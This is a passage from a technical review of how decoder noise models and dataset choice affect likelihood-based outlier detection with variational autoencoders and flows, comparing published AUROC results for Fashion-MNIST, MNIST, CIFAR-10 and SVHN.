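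The choice of $\sigma$ affects detection by changing what the network learns and, when the ELBO is the score, the balance between the reconstruction and KL terms. Yong and colleagues fix $\sigma$ at 1 and leave out the KL term, so their Gaussian score ranks images by mean squared error. Using a different fixed $\sigma$ after training would not change that ranking, but it could change a ranking based on the ELBO.

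### Learning the width of the curve

Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, argue that a VAE should learn the width instead of leaving it at 1. A decoder is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often pixel values actually occur, and a bell curve with a standard deviation as wide as the whole brightness range rarely meets that standard. The best variance for a given set of reconstructions is their mean squared error:

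$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

In the example above, the best variance is 0.01, so the best $\sigma$ is 0.1. The squared-error penalty of 392 nats is half a nat per pixel, the average for any Gaussian VAE whose variance matches its errors. An outlier with twice the squared error has a penalty of 784 nats and scores worse than the familiar images, while one with half the error has a penalty of 196 nats and scores better. Gaussian noise thus gives higher reconstruction scores to images that are easier to reproduce, whatever their brightness values.

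Many researchers adjust the same balance by hand. They keep the variance at 1 and multiply the KL term by a number $\beta$, a method known as the $\beta$-VAE. Reducing $\beta$ has the same effect as reducing the variance in proportion. On SVHN, Rybkin and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 10. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. The best value, 0.01, gave an FID of 27.9, while the standard value of 1 gave 70.4. A model that learned one variance for all pixels reached an FID of 22.3 in a single run, with a variance equivalent to $\beta = 0.006$.

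According to Rybkin and colleagues, common software averages the squared error and the KL divergence over their dimensions, although the ELBO requires sums. For an image with 784 pixels and a code with 10 coordinates, averaging gives the KL term 78 times the weight it should have relative to the squared error, which is equivalent to multiplying the variance by 78. Two papers that both report "Gaussian noise" may therefore describe very different models.

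The decoder could also learn a separate width $\sigma$ for every pixel of every image. This seems reasonable for a dataset like MNIST, where the pixels at the edges are always black and easy to predict. But Gaussian noise would then no longer be neutral, because the score for a perfect reconstruction depends on $\sigma$. A pixel with $\sigma = 0.01$ has a best score 2.3 nats higher than one with $\sigma = 0.1$. If the decoder learns a small $\sigma$ for black backgrounds, black pixels can regain an advantage.

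Separate widths also make training unstable. The OVGU AI Lab inserted the best possible variance for each pixel into the loss, which reduces the loss to the logarithm of the error. This logarithm falls to minus infinity as the error approaches zero, and training broke down once the decoder could predict even one pixel almost perfectly. Rybkin and colleagues also found that models with a variance for each pixel diverged quickly. They stabilised these models by keeping $\log\sigma$ above −6, but the images were still poor. On CIFAR-10, the stabilised models had a higher log-likelihood bound than models with one shared learned variance (7,222 versus 5,435 nats) but a worse FID (131 versus 116). Rybkin and colleagues suspect that separate variances lead a model to concentrate on a few predictable pixels at the expense of the rest of the image.

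One variance per image is a compromise between these options. With the best variance for each image, the reconstruction score becomes

$$-\frac{d}{2}\log\left(\text{mean squared error}\right) + \text{constant}$$

so halving the error of a 784-pixel image always adds 272 nats, no matter how small the error already was. Rybkin and colleagues obtained good images this way, but as an outlier score it would strongly favour flat images that a decoder can reproduce almost exactly.

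### How a Gaussian likelihood becomes infinite

Mattei and Frellsen proved that the likelihood can be unbounded when the decoder's variance is unconstrained. Their construction needs only one hidden unit in the decoder. The decoder's mean is the same training image for every latent code. The variance stays near 1 for codes in one half of the latent space and shrinks towards zero for codes in the other half.

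The chosen image is now at the centre of a spike that holds half of the total probability, and the density there grows without limit as the spike narrows. For a 784-pixel image, the log-likelihood passes 4,690 nats when the spike's standard deviation falls to 0.001. The broad curve that holds the other half of the probability still covers the other training images, so their log-likelihoods can't fall below a fixed level. The total log-likelihood over the training set therefore goes to infinity, although the model has learned just one image and can produce only that image plus noise.

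Mattei and Frellsen show that, if the variance has a minimum, no image can score higher than a perfect reconstruction at that minimum. If $\sigma$ can't go below 0.1, the limit is 1.38 nats per pixel, or about 1,085 nats for a 784-pixel image. In practice, adding a small constant to the decoder's output variance is enough to set this minimum. A variance shared by all images is safer than a separate one for each, because it can shrink only as far as the average error allows.

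### Quantized Gaussian noise

Quantized Gaussian noise splits the bell curve into 256 bins, one per brightness level. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal distribution, and brightness on the scale from 0 to 1, the probability of level $k$ (from 0 to 255) is

$$P(k) = \Phi\left(\frac{(k+\tfrac{1}{2})/255 - \hat{x}}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{(k-\tfrac{1}{2})/255 - \hat{x}}{\sigma}\right)$$

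These are probabilities, not densities, so the likelihood can't become infinite. For a mid-grey pixel at $\sigma = 0.1$, a perfect reconstruction gives a probability of about 0.016, or a log-probability of about −4.16 nats.

A black pixel's score depends on how the noise model treats the part of the curve below zero. If the bin for black has the same width as the others, a perfectly reconstructed black pixel also scores −4.16. But the 256 probabilities then add up to about 0.51, because almost half of the curve lies outside the range. The usual remedy is to extend the two end bins, so that the black bin covers everything below its upper edge and the white bin covers everything above its lower edge. This raises the black pixel's probability to 0.51 and its score to −0.68. A third option is to keep equal bins and rescale all 256 probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the black pixel a score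 of −3.48.

With tail-absorbing bins, the gap between black and mid-grey is 3.48 nats, five times the gap under Bernoulli noise. The image with 392 mid-grey pixels would start about 1,364 nats behind a black-and-white one. The size of the gap depends on the width of the curve:

| $\sigma$ | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −6.46 | 5.77 |
| 0.1 | −0.68 | −4.16 | 3.48 |
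| 0.01 | −0.55 | −1.86 | 1.31 |
| 0.001 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

A very narrow curve fits almost entirely within one bin, so the tail adds little to a black pixel's probability. A wide curve spreads a mid-grey pixel's probability over many levels, while a black pixel still receives about half of the total.

Both treatments are easy to implement. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, has a function for quantized distributions that absorbs the tails if the user specifies a lowest and a highest level. Without these limits, the bins continue beyond black and white. Each bin ends at its pixel value by default, but an example in the documentation, which LostTech reproduces, shifts the curve by half a level to centre each bin on its pixel value, as in the formula above.

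It is unclear whether Csiszárik and colleagues used equal or tail-absorbing bins in their quantized Gaussian VAEs, and the choice could matter a great deal for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. Equal bins would make their model as neutral towards pixel values as an ordinary Gaussian one, whereas tail-absorbing bins could make it favour MNIST's black backgrounds even more strongly than Bernoulli noise does.

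### Categorical noise

Under categorical noise, the softmax function turns the decoder's 256 numbers for each pixel, $a_0, \dots, a_{255}$, into probabilities. If the pixel has level $i$, its score is

$$\log p(x = i\,|\,z) = \log \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{255}\exp(a_j)}$$

The decoder can put nearly all the probability on any single pixel value, so the score for a perfect reconstruction is 0 whether the pixel is black, white or any grey in between. Swapping the labels of black and mid-grey throughout the training data would not change the formula.

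However, a score of 0 requires complete certainty, and real decoders are far from certain. The 3.20 bits per dimension that Xiao and colleagues report for their Fashion-MNIST VAE corresponds to a probability of about 0.11 per pixel. The formula also counts only the probability assigned to the true level, so a decoder that puts all its probability on level 101 gets a very low score even if the true level is 100. Training therefore leads the decoder to spread probability over a range of plausible levels, and the score depends on how wide that range is.

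Chauhan and colleagues found that the range varies with brightness. They trained a categorical VAE on the celebrity faces in CelebA and scored uniform images at brightness levels from 0 to 255. The scores were highest near black and white and lowest for greys, much like those of their continuous Bernoulli VAE. To find the cause, they averaged the decoder's output probabilities over all test pixels at each of five true levels between 25 and 229. The averaged distributions had narrow peaks near the ends of the scale and wider ones in the middle.

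They attribute this to edge effects. Suppose a decoder spreads its probability evenly over every level within 10 of its prediction. Around mid-grey, that range contains 21 levels, so each gets a score of log(1/21), or −3.04. At black, there are no levels below zero, so the range contains only 11 and each scores −2.40. The same uncertainty therefore gives a score 0.65 nats lower at mid-grey than at black. This resembles the effect of the end bins in a quantized Gaussian, except that the decoder learns it from the data.

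Edge effects may not be the only cause, because a categorical decoder can also become more certain about pixel values that are common and predictable in its training images, such as the black background in Fashion-MNIST. This effect would depend on the training data, so it could differ in a VAE trained on another dataset.

Chauhan and colleagues also varied the contrast of artificial images. High-contrast images have more pixels near black and white, and the continuous Bernoulli VAE gave them higher reconstruction scores. The categorical VAE gave them lower scores because it reconstructed them less accurately. So despite the U shape, a categorical VAE doesn't always give its highest scores to stark black-and-white images.

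### Measuring the preference for black pixels

The formulas assume perfect reconstruction, but a trained network makes errors that might outweigh the effect they describe. Yong and colleagues compared each image's score with its proportion of zero-valued pixels. They used an ensemble of five autoencoders trained on Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST as the outlier dataset, and averaged the log-likelihood of each reconstruction. The correlation was 0.81 with Bernoulli noise and 0.87 with continuous Bernoulli noise. They found no such dependence with Gaussian noise.

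These figures come from ordinary autoencoders rather than a VAE. A correlation alone also doesn't show that black pixels cause the high scores. MNIST digits have more black than images of clothes, but they are also simpler, which may make them easier to reconstruct. The Gaussian result makes simplicity less likely to be the main explanation, because easier reconstruction should have raised the Gaussian scores too.

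Yong and colleagues trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST with Bernoulli noise. When they gave it digits, it produced shapes that looked more like clothes. The digits still scored about as similar to their poor reconstructions under the Bernoulli formula as real clothes did to theirs. They scored as less similar than the clothes did on three other measures, including mean squared error. The network and its outputs were the same in every case, so the disagreement must come from the formula.

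Chauhan and colleagues measured the bias more directly by plotting a continuous Bernoulli VAE's log-likelihoods for uniform images against brightness. The curve had almost the same shape as the curve of perfect-reconstruction scores, which suggests that the noise model's formula, not the KL term or reconstruction errors, produced most of the differences in likelihood. The same pattern appeared in real images. The Fashion-MNIST test images with the highest likelihoods had large black areas, and those with the lowest had many intermediate greys.

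### The noise models compared

The table gives perfect-reconstruction scores in nats per pixel. The last column shows how much lower the image with 392 mid-grey pixels scores than a pure black-and-white image of the same size when both are reconstructed perfectly. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the continuous Bernoulli and Gaussian scores are densities while the scores for discrete levels are probabilities.

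| Noise model | Legitimate pixel values | Black | Mid-grey | Handicap of the half-grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | 0 and 1 only | 0 | −0.69 | 272 |
| Continuous Bernoulli, $\lambda$ limited to 0.0001–0.9999 | 0 to 1 | 2.22 | 0 | 870 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.1$ | All real numbers | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Quantized Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.1$, end bins absorb the tails | 256 levels | −0.68 | −4.16 | 1,364 |
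| Quantized Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.1$, equal bins | All whole-number levels, including impossible ones | −4.16 | −4.16 | 0 |
| Categorical | 256 levels | 0 | 0 | 0 in theory; trained models can favour black and white |

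## What happens when the noise model changes, and when the datasets swap roles?

Under Bernoulli noise, a perfectly reconstructed black pixel scores higher than a grey one, whereas under Gaussian noise with a fixed width they score the same. If this matters in trained networks, switching to Gaussian noise should stop a VAE trained on clothes from giving digits high likelihoods. *Modeling assumptions and evaluation schemes* (Butepage, Poklukar and Kragic, 2019) had already argued that the choice of $p(x|z)$ biases VAE likelihoods for unfamiliar data. Studies by Csiszárik and colleagues and by Yong and colleagues then compared noise models directly. Both also swapped the datasets, so that the inliers of one experiment became the outliers of the next. Gaussian noise fixed the problem with clothes and digits. But when the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on house numbers,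 switching to Gaussian noise turned a weak detector into one that was usually wrong.

### How the two studies measured it

Csiszárik and colleagues scored images with the full ELBO. They trained every model five times, for 100 epochs each, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the AUROC. The latent code has 10 dimensions for grey images and 100 for colour images. The colour encoder has four convolutional layers, with 32 filters in the first and 256 in the last. Their Gaussian VAEs use one variance for all pixels, either fixed or learned, but they don't state which option they used for the published results.

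Yong and colleagues scored images with the reconstruction term alone. They used smaller networks, with two convolutional layers for grey images and three for colour, and trained them for 20 passes. The latent codes had 20 numbers for either grey dataset, 50 for SVHN and 100 for CIFAR-10. They fixed the Gaussian variance at 1. They averaged each image's score over 100 random samples from the VAE, but they report only one AUROC per setting and don't show how much it varies between training runs.

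When Yong's group swapped SVHN and CIFAR-10, they changed the latent size along with the training data, which slightly complicates the comparison. Csiszárik and colleagues kept the latent size at 100 in their colour experiments.

### Gaussian noise repairs one pair and worsens another

The table gives the AUROCs for the VAEs in both studies. In the column headings, the training set comes before the arrow and the outliers after it.

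| Study | Noise model | Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csiszárik and colleagues | Bernoulli | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| | Quantized Gaussian | – | – | 0.19 | – |
| Yong and colleagues | Bernoulli | 0.393 | 1.00 | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| | Continuous Bernoulli | 0.301 | 1.00 | 0.609 | 0.435 |
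| | Gaussian | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.973 |

For VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, switching from Bernoulli to Gaussian noise almost eliminated the problem with MNIST. In two groups' experiments, a random clothing image scored higher than a random digit in 98% and 99% of pairs with Gaussian noise, compared with 46% and 39% with Bernoulli noise. The groups used different scores, networks and code lengths, so the improvement does not depend on the details of one setup.

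Continuous Bernoulli noise had an even lower AUROC on this pair, 0.301, although it is a proper density over grey values and the ordinary Bernoulli formula is not. The missing normalising constant therefore cannot be why Bernoulli noise fails here. The result fits the perfect-reconstruction scores, since continuous Bernoulli noise favours black pixels more than ordinary Bernoulli noise does.

For VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, switching to Gaussian noise had the opposite effect. The AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.59 to 0.25 in one study and from 0.604 to 0.045 in the other. The Gaussian score of Yong and colleagues ranks images by squared error, so an AUROC of 0.045 means that their network, trained on animals and vehicles, reconstructed a random house number more accurately than a random CIFAR-10 image in about 95% of pairs.

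They found that the reconstructions of house numbers closely resembled the originals. They thought the network had learned to copy its input instead of learning what the training images had in common. They tried sparsity and regularisation, but neither prevented this.

Quantized Gaussian noise gave 0.19, slightly worse than the ordinary Gaussian. The quantized version assigns probabilities to discrete brightness levels, so the poor Gaussian result on CIFAR-10 isn't a side effect of using densities. Csiszárik and colleagues report quantized-noise results only for this direction.

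Random latent codes don't explain the results either. Besides the VAE, Yong and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder and three Bayesian autoencoders, which learn a distribution over the network's weights instead of a single set of weights. Across all five models, the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 with Bernoulli noise and from 0.945 to 0.987 with Gaussian noise. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.60 with Bernoulli noise and from 0.038 to 0.094 with Gaussian noise. The ordinary autoencoder follows the same pattern as the VAE, even though it has no randomness in its code and no KL term.

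Both papers summarise their findings more favourably than these figures warrant. Csiszárik and colleagues write in their introduction that the phenomenon "diminishes" with Gaussian noise, which is true for the grey images but not for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. Yong and colleagues conclude that the simplest fix is to switch to a Gaussian likelihood, although they found no good result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Chauhan and colleagues overstate in the other direction when they write that the Gaussian approach does not work well on natural images, since it works very well with SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

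### Poor detection is not always an inversion

Csiszárik and colleagues state that VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 have the problem under all three noise models. But their Bernoulli figure is 0.59, which means that a random CIFAR-10 image outscored a random house-number image more often than not. The figure hardly varied over five runs, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero.

This may be because they count any AUROC below 0.6 as a failed baseline elsewhere in the paper, and 0.59 just meets that definition. A score of 0.59 is certainly too low for a usable detector, but grouping it with 0.25 and 0.19 hides the effect of the noise model. The Bernoulli VAE separated the datasets poorly, whereas the Gaussian VAEs separated them fairly well but in the wrong order.

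With the Bernoulli VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, likelihood barely separated clothes from digits, and the digits weren't consistently more likely. The AUROC of 0.46 has a standard deviation of 0.05, so it is less than one standard deviation below chance. The test clothes averaged 0.44 bits per dimension and the digits 0.45, so the digits were very slightly less likely on average.

The inversion became clearer with longer codes. Csiszárik and colleagues repeated the Bernoulli experiment with more latent numbers and report a single figure for each larger size:

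| Latent size | AUROC | Bits per dimension, clothes | Bits per dimension, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 250 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

They did not report the same test with Gaussian noise, so it is unclear whether the AUROC of 0.98 would hold with a longer code. A longer code might let the network reconstruct digits as accurately as clothes, and the Gaussian reconstruction term would then no longer separate them.

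*Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (Glazunov and Zarras, 2022) later confirmed the Bernoulli results in all four directions. Glazunov and Zarras trained VAEs with Bernoulli noise and a distribution over the decoder's weights. They drew 200 decoders from this distribution, estimated each image's likelihood under each decoder by importance sampling, and averaged the estimates. They repeated this with three methods of learning the distribution, so the results below are given as ranges.

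| Training set | Outliers | AUROC of the average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.25–0.40 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.97–1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.60 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.57–0.59 |

Three groups have measured the AUROC of Bernoulli VAEs on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, one using the reconstruction term, one the ELBO and one an importance-sampled likelihood. All three found about 0.6, so the choice of score apparently makes little difference for this pair. Averaging over 200 decoders did not remove the inversion on Fashion-MNIST.

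### Letters, digits and clothes

Csiszárik and colleagues also included EMNIST-Letters, a dataset of handwritten letters that look much like MNIST digits. The table gives their AUROCs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training set | Outliers | Bernoulli | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Letters | 0.61 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.00) |
| Letters | Fashion-MNIST | 0.98 (0.00) | 0.80 (0.07) |
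| MNIST | Letters | 0.99 (0.00) | 0.78 (0.14) |
| Letters | MNIST | 0.58 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.17) |

With Bernoulli noise, a VAE trained on clothes is poor at detecting letters, just as it is with digits, and Gaussian noise fixes this. But switching to Gaussian noise lowers the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.80 for a VAE trained on letters and tested against clothes, and from 0.99 to 0.78 for one trained on digits and tested against letters.

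One likely reason is that the Bernoulli formula's preference for black pixels, though harmful in other cases, helps a VAE trained on thin strokes over a black background. The formula penalises grey, and clothes contain much more grey than the VAE's own test images. Gaussian noise removes this unearned advantage. This would also explain the result for digits against letters, but only if the letters contain more grey than the digits, which the study doesn't measure.

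The Gaussian results also vary much more between runs. The AUROC for letters against digits is 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so a run one standard deviation below the average would be at chance. The apparent improvement over Bernoulli noise, from 0.58 to 0.67, could easily be luck. Csiszárik and colleagues say this direction is difficult because the two datasets look similar.

The study compared Bernoulli and Gaussian noise in eight directions, six with grey images and two with colour. Gaussian noise gave a higher AUROC in four and a lower one in the other four. It raised the average from about 0.72 to 0.79, but the worst result fell from 0.46 to 0.25. Someone who doesn't know in advance what the outliers will look like cannot rely on the better average, because the Gaussian VAE failed more severely on CIFAR-10 than the Bernoulli VAE did in any of these comparisons.

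### Categorical noise fails on both pairs

Neither study tested categorical noise, which the first VAE experiments probably used. Xiao and colleagues did, and they trained VAEs on SVHN as well as on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows how well plain likelihood detected each kind of outlier, measured by AUROC on 5,000 images per dataset. These values differ slightly from the 0.165 and 0.161 that Xiao and colleagues report for their two main dataset pairs in an initial experiment.

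| Outliers | Trained on Fashion-MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.201 | 0.008 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | 0.074 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | – | 0.982 |
| SVHN | 0.999 | 0.193 | – |
| Constant images | 0.928 | 0.258 | 0.213 |
| Random noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the categorical VAE behaves much like a Gaussian one. It ranks SVHN higher whichever dataset it was trained on, so its AUROC is 0.193 when trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.982 when trained on SVHN. When trained on clothes and tested on digits, it fails as the Bernoulli VAE does, but more severely. Xiao and colleagues omit the figures for VAEs trained on MNIST because every method they tested worked almost perfectly in that setting.

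So none of these noise models works on both pairs of datasets. Bernoulli and continuous Bernoulli noise fail on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and are only slightly better than chance on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Gaussian noise works on the greyscale pair but fails badly on the colour pair, and categorical noise fails on both.

The CIFAR-10 column also shows that house numbers are not an unusually difficult case. The VAE gave handwritten digits higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 test photographs in more than 99% of pairs, although digits look even less like CIFAR-10 than house numbers do. Its likelihoods were close to uninformative when the outliers were also varied photographs, with an AUROC of 0.465 for the faces in CelebA and 0.494 for the scenes in LSUN.

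With the VAE trained on SVHN, likelihood worked very well for distinguishing SVHN test images from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images. But the model gave constant (blank) images higher likelihoods than SVHN test images in about 79% of pairs, a failure that a researcher who tested only on those three datasets would have missed.

The inversion in the categorical VAEs persisted when Xiao and colleagues changed the weight of the KL term or the size of the network. When they multiplied the KL term by values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10, the AUROC stayed between 0.15 and 0.23 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and between 0.15 and 0.19 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. When they trained networks with between a quarter and four times as many convolutional channels, the AUROC on these pairs never rose above 0.24.

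### Does the training set change the ranking?

A single AUROC isn't enough to tell how much of a ranking comes from training. A VAE trained on SVHN with an AUROC of 0.97 may have learned what house numbers look like, or it may score house numbers higher whatever it was trained on. Comparing the AUROCs before and after swapping the datasets helps to distinguish these possibilities, and the published tables contain the numbers needed.

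Take one image from dataset A and one from dataset B, and score both with a model trained on A and a model trained on B. Each model is right if it gives its own dataset's image the higher score. If both models put the same image on top, exactly one of them is right. If each puts its own image on top, both are right, and if each puts the other's image on top, neither is. Averaging over all pairs gives

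$$\text{AUROC}_{A \to B} + \text{AUROC}_{B \to A} = 1 + P(\text{both right}) - P(\text{both wrong})$$

If a score ranked the images in the same order whatever the training set, as a score based only on the amount of black in an image would, the two AUROCs would add up to 1. The sum would reach 2 if each model always ranked images from its own dataset higher. This comparison assumes that both models score the same test images.

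The next table applies this check to the results above. The sums are calculated from the published AUROCs and do not appear in the papers. For Glazunov and Zarras, the table uses the first of their three methods.

| Noise model | Study | Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | CIFAR-10 and SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | Csiszárik and colleagues | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Bernoulli | Yong and colleagues | 1.39 | 1.06 |
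| Bernoulli | Glazunov and Zarras | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| Continuous Bernoulli | Yong and colleagues | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| Categorical | Xiao and colleagues | about 1.2 | 1.18 |
| Gaussian | Csiszárik and colleagues | 1.95 | 1.17 |
| Gaussian | Yong and colleagues | 1.99 | 1.02 |

The Gaussian VAEs of Yong and colleagues provide the sharpest contrast. On the grey dataset pair, their sum of 1.99 means that each model gave the higher score to the image from the dataset it was trained on in at least 98% of image pairs, so the training set almost completely determined which image scored higher.

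For the colour pair, the sum is only 1.02. The VAE trained on CIFAR-10 ranked the house number above the photograph in 95.5% of pairs, and the VAE trained on SVHN did so in 97.3%, so the two models must have agreed on at least 92.8% of pairs. The SVHN model's AUROC of 0.973 is therefore weak evidence that it learned to recognise house numbers, because the CIFAR-10 model ranked the datasets in nearly the same way without training on any house numbers. The other four kinds of autoencoder in the study have similar sums under the Gaussian noise model, between 1.94 and 1.98 for the grey pair and close to 1.01 or 1.02 for the colour pair.

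Two models' AUROCs can sum to nearly 1 even if the models rank images differently, because pairs that both models get right can cancel pairs that both get wrong. The Bernoulli VAEs of Yong and colleagues have a sum of 1.06 on the colour pair, from AUROCs of 0.604 and 0.455. With AUROCs this close to chance, the models could disagree on as many as 85% of pairs and still produce the same sum. The Gaussian result is more informative because its AUROCs are close to 0 and 1, so the models can disagree on only a small share of pairs. Both sums cover only pairs with one image from each dataset, so even models that agree on every such pair could rank the images within each dataset differently.

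The sum can be near 1 even when training has changed the likelihoods. If house numbers already scored higher than the photographs, training on SVHN can raise their scores considerably without changing the ranking.

The Bernoulli results on clothes and digits lie in between. The VAE trained on MNIST ranked the digit higher in virtually every pair. The one trained on Fashion-MNIST ranked the clothing higher in 39% of pairs in Yong's study, so changing the training set still left the digit on top in about 61%. The Bernoulli VAE learned something about clothes, but not enough to overcome whatever favours digits in the remaining pairs.

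Csiszárik and colleagues found a sum of 1.17 for the colour pair with Gaussian noise, higher than the 1.02 that Yong and colleagues found. Training somewhat affected the order in Csiszárik and colleagues' models, but both models still ranked the house number higher in at least 67% of pairs. The cause of the gap is unclear because the studies differ in the score, the variance, the networks and the length of training.

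Testing in only one direction can make a poor score look good. Glazunov and Zarras warn that a researcher who trains on MNIST and tests on Fashion-MNIST may get good results "only by chance", and they recommend testing every pair of datasets in both directions. Chauhan and colleagues also warn against claims that rest on a single difficult pair. In their experiments, a corrected score that did well for CIFAR-10 against SVHN did worse after they swapped the datasets.

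### SVHN's test images are easier than its training images

Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that the SVHN training and test images do not come from the same distribution. This is a further problem for all the SVHN figures above, because an AUROC for a VAE trained on SVHN treats the test images as familiar on the assumption that they do.

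They measured this with the FID, which is lower for more similar sets of images. They drew two separate random sets of 10,000 images from the SVHN training data and one from the test data, and repeated this five times. The average FID between the two training sets was 3.3, whereas the FID between a training set and a test set was 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both comparisons gave 5.2. When they merged SVHN's training and test images and split them again at random, the difference disappeared.

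The mismatch has little effect on classifiers, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long, but it clearly affects likelihoods. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler trained a diffusion model and a VAE on the official training images, and both gave the test images higher likelihoods than the training images, a mild likelihood inversion within a single dataset. One would normally expect training images to score slightly higher, as they did with the reshuffled data. A second VAE also gave the test images higher likelihoods at first, but the order reversed once it began to overfit. The researchers conclude that the test set contains the same kinds of images as the training set, but with a larger share of easy ones.

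When SVHN is the training set, its easy test images get higher scores than typical house numbers would. This makes detection of CIFAR-10 look better than it is, so the AUROCs of 0.92, 0.973 and 0.982 are probably too high. When CIFAR-10 is the training set, the same easy images are the outliers and make the inversion look worse, so the AUROCs of 0.25, 0.193 and 0.045 are probably too low. The Glow results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN have the same bias because they also used SVHN test images.

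The size of the bias is unknown, because all these results predate its discovery and used the official split. It is unlikely to explain the whole inversion, because Yong's Gaussian VAE gives the house number the higher likelihood in more than 95% of comparisons, and the test set is only somewhat easier than the training set. The sums for swapped pairs should be more reliable than the separate AUROCs, since the easy test images raise one AUROC and lower the other.

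## Why do simpler images win in one direction and not in the other?

House numbers look simpler than the photographs in CIFAR-10, and Gaussian VAEs trained on either dataset usually give the house numbers higher scores. Digits look simpler than clothes, but a Gaussian VAE trained on clothes gives the clothes higher scores. An explanation based on simplicity has to account for both results. The earliest such explanation, from Nalisnick and colleagues, compares how much pixel values vary in each dataset. It fits the house-number result fairly well but needs a correction to fit the digit result.

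### The second-order approximation

The quantity to explain is the average log-likelihood of the outliers minus that of the inliers, under a model trained on the inliers. If it is positive, the outliers score higher on average. A neural network's log-likelihood is too complicated to average by hand, so Nalisnick and colleagues replaced it with a quadratic function around some central image $x_0$:

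$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top(x - x_0) + \frac{1}{2}(x - x_0)^\top H\,(x - x_0)$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the log-likelihood at $x_0$, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature. The first term is the same for both datasets, so it cancels in the subtraction. If both datasets have the same mean image and $x_0$ is that mean, the slope term averages to zero. This leaves

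$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[H\,(\Sigma_{\text{out}} - \Sigma_{\text{in}})\right]$$

The covariance matrices $\Sigma$ describe how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, suppose the curvature is −1, the inliers have variance 1 and the outliers have variance 0.5. The outliers then score 0.25 nats higher on average, because they lie closer to the peak of the log-likelihood.

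Nalisnick and colleagues applied the formula to the version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. They assumed that the covariance matrices are diagonal, which reduces the curvature to one factor per colour channel:

$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\left(v_{\text{in},c} - v_{\text{out},c}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the flow's code distribution, and $\alpha_c$ depends on the flow's learned weights. The variance $v_c$ of a channel is a sum over all 1,024 pixel positions, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

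| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 68.1 |
| SVHN | 49.6 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Difference | 12.3 | 6.5 | 14.5 |

SVHN varies less than CIFAR-10 in every channel, and the formula multiplies each channel's difference in variance by a square, which can't be negative. It therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the flow learns. Consistent with this, neither an ensemble nor early stopping removed the inversion. Replacing the normal code distribution with a Laplace or logistic one would not reverse the prediction either. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

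The formula also predicts the asymmetry. When SVHN is the training set, the difference in variances changes sign, so CIFAR-10 should get the lower likelihood, and it does. The formula also fits the results for ImageNet, which has the highest variance of the colour datasets that the group compared. The Glow model trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN and both CIFAR datasets than to ImageNet itself, and the lead was largest for SVHN, which has the lowest variance. Moving every pixel closer to mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

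### Limits of the approximation

The sign is certain only for constant-volume flows. In an ordinary Glow model, the volume term also has curvature, which could strengthen or cancel the effect. The derivation also treats the flow's second derivatives as zero, which is exact for a linear flow but not for a stack of layers that contain neural networks. The derivation doesn't apply directly to a VAE, because a VAE's likelihood has a different form.

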